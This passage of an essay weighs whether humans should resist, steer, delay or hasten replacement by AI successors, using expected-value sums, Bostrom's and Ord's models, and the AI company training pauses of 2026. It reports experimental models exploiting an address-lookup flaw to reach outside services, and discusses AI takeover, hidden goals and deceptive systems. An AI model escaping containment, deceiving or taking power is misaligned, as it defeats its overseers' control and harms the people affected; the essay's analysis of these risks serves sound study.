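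A bigger difficulty is that people may lower the standard as replacement approaches. If expecting an outcome makes it look better, as it did for some voters and students, people could come to "gladly prefer" a successor they would have rejected ten years earlier. Those who want the condition to remain a real test should write down what would count as failure before they know which system is likely to win.

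### What steering is worth

A calculation shows why steering can be worthwhile even when replacement is certain. Suppose we score continued human rule at 100, a good succession at 60 and a bad one at 0. These scores and the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

If replacement is certain and has a 40 percent chance of being good, the expected value of the future is

$$0.40 \times 60 + 0.60 \times 0 = 24.$$

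If people can raise the chance of a good succession to 45 percent, the expected value rises to

$$0.45 \times 60 + 0.55 \times 0 = 27.$$

Neither sum includes the score for human rule. Steering is worth 3 points because it makes good succession 5 percentage points more likely, and good succession scores 60 points higher than bad succession.

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that replacement is avoidable after all, and that resistance would then succeed half the time. Resistance has a 2.5 percent chance of keeping humans in charge. If people both resist and steer, the expected value is

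$$0.025 \times 100 + 0.975 \times 27 \approx 28.8.$$

On these numbers, steering is the better choice for anyone who can do only one of the two. Resistance alone would raise the value from 24 to 25.9, a gain of 1.9 points, while steering would add 3. But if the chance that replacement is avoidable were only a little higher, at 8 percent instead of 5, resistance alone would add slightly more than 3 points and become the better choice.

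People also rank the outcomes differently. The table keeps the original probabilities and changes only the scores.

| Human rule | Good succession | Bad succession | Neither steer nor resist | Steer | Steer and resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 24 | 27 | 28.8 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 45 | 45.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 60 | −100 | −36 | −28 | −24.8 |

The second row could describe someone like Faggella, who prefers a good succession to human rule. Steering is worth even more to this person, but resistance still helps a little, because human rule scores 60 and the average succession only 45. This person has a reason to stop resisting only when the chance of a good succession passes 60 percent. So someone who favors worthy successors and someone who defends human rule could support the same treaty for many years.

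The person in the third row thinks every succession is equally terrible, so steering is worthless to her and her only hope is the small chance of prevention. In the last row, a bad succession is far worse than nothing, perhaps because humans survive it in misery. Steering then gains 8 points instead of 3, because the outcome it makes less likely is much worse.

These sums leave out the possibility that steering and resistance interfere with each other. A ban that careful companies obey and reckless ones ignore could make a bad succession more likely. In the original example, resistance does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a good succession from 45 percent to below about 42. Steering could also interfere with resistance if governments busy negotiating the terms of a handover stop trying to prevent it.

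### If competition also picks the successors

All of this assumes that people can change the chance of a good succession. The strongest objection is that they cannot, because the competition that makes replacement certain will also determine what the successors are like. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order and "in roughly the same way". If a system that spares humans uses more land and energy than one that does not, the second may eventually win, whatever its designers intended. People would then be unable to change the 40 percent in the calculation, or the true figure might have been close to zero all along.

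If this is right, steering is futile, which would undercut Sutton's advice to try to make succession good. People who expect good successors would also have to explain why competition would favor goodness.

How far the objection succeeds depends on what good values cost the systems that have them. Suppose considerate AI systems start with nine times as much power as ruthless ones, but lose ground each year by a fraction $s$. After $t$ years, the ratio of considerate to ruthless power is

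$$r_t = 9(1 - s)^t.$$

If being considerate reduces the considerate systems' power relative to the others by 20 percent a year, the two sides are equal in about 10 years. At 1 percent a year, that takes about 219 years, and with no reduction the considerate systems keep their lead forever. In this model, even a small yearly reduction eventually erases the lead, but while the considerate systems hold most of the power, they could use it to restrain the others, as Moravec imagined law-abiding robot companies doing.

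Biology gives some reason to think competition constrains abilities more than character. Octopuses have eyes much like a wolf's, but they mostly live alone, while wolves feed one another's pups. Drago adds that even eyes vary, since humans have two and most spiders have eight. However, wolves and octopuses can both survive partly because they live in different places and eat different things. AI systems that all compete for the same electricity and chips might have less room to differ.

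The oil states that Keller and Moravec disagreed about are a closer comparison. Drago says that most such states have treated their people badly, with exceptions usually where citizens could credibly threaten the government. So the incentives strongly favor bad treatment but don't guarantee it. The exceptions are not very comforting, since Drago expects automated repression to remove that threat.

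Researchers could also look for evidence in AI systems themselves. They could train pairs of systems that differ only in whether they will deceive customers, have them run competing simulated businesses, and measure how much profit honesty costs. They could check whether companies under the same commercial pressure produce systems whose characters remain different over time. And they could let systems help design their replacements and see which values survive several generations.

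Sutton raised a version of that last problem with Patel. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the AI's mind or destroy it, so he expects corruption to be a serious concern for such systems. The people who choose an AI's initial values will have a lasting influence if it learns to protect those values, but otherwise even a worthy successor may not remain worthy.

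## Whether to delay or hasten a fixed outcome

People who cannot prevent replacement may still be able to change when it comes. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that this is true of full automation, but they call it misguided to want to postpone automation for the sake of human labor.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, makes a similar prediction but gives the opposite advice. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers argue that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Both groups think the technology is coming, but they disagree about what people would gain or lose before it arrives.

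### Why "only a delay" is not "no difference"

The founders write that barriers to a technology "will only delay the inevitable". The word "only" makes a delay sound unimportant. But doctors can only delay death, and hardly anyone thinks this makes medicine pointless. Surgery can give a patient another 30 years of life.

Suppose replacement means human extinction and nothing can prevent it. Delaying it by a year would still give about 8.2 billion people up to another year each. At today's life expectancy of roughly 73 years, that is about 110 million lifetimes. A delay of one day would add about 22 million years of life, and an engineer who brought the date forward by a day would take away as much. Counting deaths would not show this difference, because everyone dies on either date.

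Now suppose that AI systems take over, treat people well and cure every disease. During any delay, people would die whom those cures would have saved. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, each day of delay would mean 170,000 more of them.

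Neither delaying AI nor hastening it is a precaution without drawbacks. Someone who is sure that AI will cause extinction should want to delay it as long as possible, while someone who is sure that it will bring cures should want it as soon as possible.

### The break-even point

Most people are sure of neither, and they have to weigh the lives lost by waiting against any reduction in the risk. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or prevent all deaths. Let $N$ be the number of people alive and $D$ the number who die each year without AI. Let $p$ be the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives now, and $p'$ the chance if it arrives a year later. The expected number of deaths is then

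- $pN$ if AI arrives now
- $D + p'(N - D)$ if it arrives a year later, since $D$ people die during the wait and the rest then face the smaller risk.

Waiting costs fewer lives if

$$p - p' > \frac{D}{N}(1 - p').$$

With 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, $D/N$ is about 0.0076. If the remaining risk is small, a year's delay therefore benefits people now alive if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent would justify the delay, but reducing it only to 9.5 percent would not.

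The required reduction is smaller when the remaining risk is large, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died anyway. If the risk after the delay is still 50 percent, the required reduction is only about 0.38 percentage points. Separately, the required reduction is about half as large if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. It changes little if cures take ten years to reach everybody, because a year's delay moves the whole schedule back a year and still results in about one year's worth of preventable deaths.

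Counting lives ignores how much longer each person would have lived, and most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI cured today's diseases without slowing aging, so that each person it saved gained ten years on average, while the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. A year's delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points, a quarter of the earlier figure. If AI could also make old people young again, an 80-year-old would lose as much by dying during the delay as a child would, and the break-even point would return to about 0.75 points.

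The cut in risk needed to justify a delay also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, so for her own survival a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would need a cut of nearly 10 points. Adding up everyone's interests hides this conflict, and a government that prioritized the sick would give the patient's interests more weight.

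### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies the choice in much more detail, again counting only people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease will kill her fairly soon.

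He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds when $x$ is below about 97 percent.

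This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable cannot use the comparison at all, because they have ruled out "never" and can only ask when it will arrive.

Bostrom usually recommends delaying superintelligence by less than ten years, and often by much less. Waiting achieves little if safety research is getting nowhere, and if research is going very fast, the risk soon falls far enough that a long wait is unnecessary. He recommends the longest delays when progress is fairly slow but still useful. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because the extra centuries of life that superintelligence could bring matter less to them. This may not hold if they expect that life to be much better as well as longer.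 A dislike of gambling also favors waiting, and Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

His most distinctive advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides the delay into the time before anyone can build the system and a pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the real system to study, with a burst lasting weeks or months and then perhaps a year of slower gains. In many of his scenarios it is best to pause for a few months or years once the system is built, and in some it is also worth hurrying to build it. When researchers can also test the system, the best launch date depends on the results. They should launch soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

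This plan requires someone who can hold back a finished system while competitors catch up and keep it contained during testing. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

His model also overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which fits the 40 years people have left on average. But that rate implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million he gives elsewhere. It is too high for the early years because the world's population is young, and most people alive today will die decades from now.

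The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, so waiting the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the simple sum above, a death rate of one in 40 puts the break-even point at 2.05 points, so people should launch at once. At the actual death rate, the break-even point is 0.62 points, so they should wait about ten years, until the risk is close to 7 percent. Because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, the best wait would be somewhat shorter than this, but still well above zero.

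Cures that did not depend on superintelligence would further strengthen the case for delay. In Bostrom's example, a population is confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years might then make sense, since most people could expect to live to see the launch. AI systems that search for drugs but hold no power could therefore remove much of the harm of postponing replacement. The founders of Mechanize count cures in favor of full automation, but their reason to hurry weakens with each cure that narrower systems can deliver first.

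### When the end date moves too

The calculations so far cover only people alive today, leaving out future generations and the welfare of the successors. Bostrom sets both aside in his paper, but notes that he reached a very different result in 2003, when he considered all possible future people. He concluded then that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

To see why, suppose that civilization could last another million years, that each year would be equally valuable, and that its end date is fixed. A year's delay would then lose about a millionth of that value, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the future at all by more than about 0.0001 percentage points. People who think we have no reason to bring future generations into existence would reject this calculation.

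A defender of haste might answer that reaching a better world a year sooner benefits everyone who comes later. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, shows in *On the value of advancing progress* (2024) that this depends on how the future ends. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything permanently a year ahead of where it would have been. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. The burst shifts this curve a year to the left, and the effect on the total area depends on where the curve stops.

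Suppose humanity has five years left, this year is worth 10 points, and each year after is worth one point more than the last.

| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60 |
| Progress comes a year early, and the end date stays the same | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 65 |
| Progress comes a year early, and so does the end | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |

Bringing everything forward has lasting value only if the end does not come forward too. If the end date does not change, humanity swaps its worst year for an extra year at the best level, a gain of 5 points. If the end also moves earlier, humanity reaches the same best level but loses a year on the way.

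An asteroid would presumably arrive on the same day however fast technology advanced. But if humanity's own technology causes its extinction, faster progress probably makes that happen sooner. Ord thinks our ignorance about which is more likely undermines the usual case for speeding everything up. He suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others.

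One can still argue for haste by giving later losses less weight. *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?* reproduces a passage with the objection that this amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". That may be too harsh when the people who gain are dying patients, whose claims are at least as urgent as anyone's. But a person who supports haste for their sake should admit that others might be worse off as a result.

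Whether to delay or hasten replacement depends on whether the curve continues after humans lose power. If AI kills everyone and leaves a world without feeling, the curve ends at replacement, and hastening replacement makes it end sooner. If the successors have good lives, the curve continues with them. Hastening replacement then gives them an earlier start, which adds to the total if their end date is fixed and otherwise may add nothing. Someone who cares about the successors also has a reason to delay, since a year spent finding out whether they will suffer, or feel anything at all, takes up a tiny part of a future that might last for ages.

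People who accept that future generations matter can still favor taking some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates how much risk it would be rational to accept, and finds that a few percent could easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. If so, the people deciding when to launch may want to do it sooner than humanity as a whole should, and better safety techniques could tempt them to launch even earlier.

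### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

All this was hypothetical until 2026, when two leading AI companies interrupted their own training. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September, its second halt in three months, and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach services outside the company. This incident is an awkward precedent for Bostrom's plan to build the system quickly and study it safely before release.

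Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's November 30 announcement. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its goals match what people intend.

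The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is much smaller than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days, which the project's forecasters think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers have not stopped working, so when pretraining starts they can use what they learned in the meantime.

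The delay may still be worthwhile. If AI would prevent every death, a three-day delay would lead to at most about 510,000 more deaths. By the earlier calculation, the delay would be justified if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 16,000. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might plausibly achieve that, but nobody has measured whether it did.

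Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Several forecasts based on the AI Futures Project's models suggest what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Milestone | Estimated delay |
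|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. Gould and Bostock explain that companies would continue their research with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped that pacing could gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this.

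The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After seeing the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Driving more slowly gives the passengers more time even if the car is certain to go over the edge, but it helps them survive only if they use that time to find out where the edge is.

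### One company and many

These pauses were partial, so they do not show what would happen if a leading company stopped completely. If one did, the company behind it would probably reach the same point a few months later. Amodei says that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. If all the American companies stopped together, they could therefore delay the most advanced AI by perhaps a year.

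A company's example might have a larger effect than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a leader that slowed down might also slow its followers by reducing the pressure to catch up.

Joint action would not have the same limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. A company may therefore want the whole industry to slow down but refuse to go first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has said that society may need time to adapt to new capabilities, and the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao has called for a coordinated slowdown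 as a matter of survival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Verification matters because a company that can check on its rivals has less reason to fear that they are racing in secret.

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than Amodei. He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

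A ten-year delay needs a much larger benefit to justify it. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, delaying it until 2040 could lead to about 620 million deaths that AI would have prevented. By the earlier calculation, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone's death by about 7.5 percentage points to be a net benefit to people now alive. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent could not justify the delay on those grounds, but someone who thinks ten years of research would reduce the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent easily could.

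Nobody has yet tried a joint, verified slowdown, so the company pauses of 2026 are little evidence about whether one would work. Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
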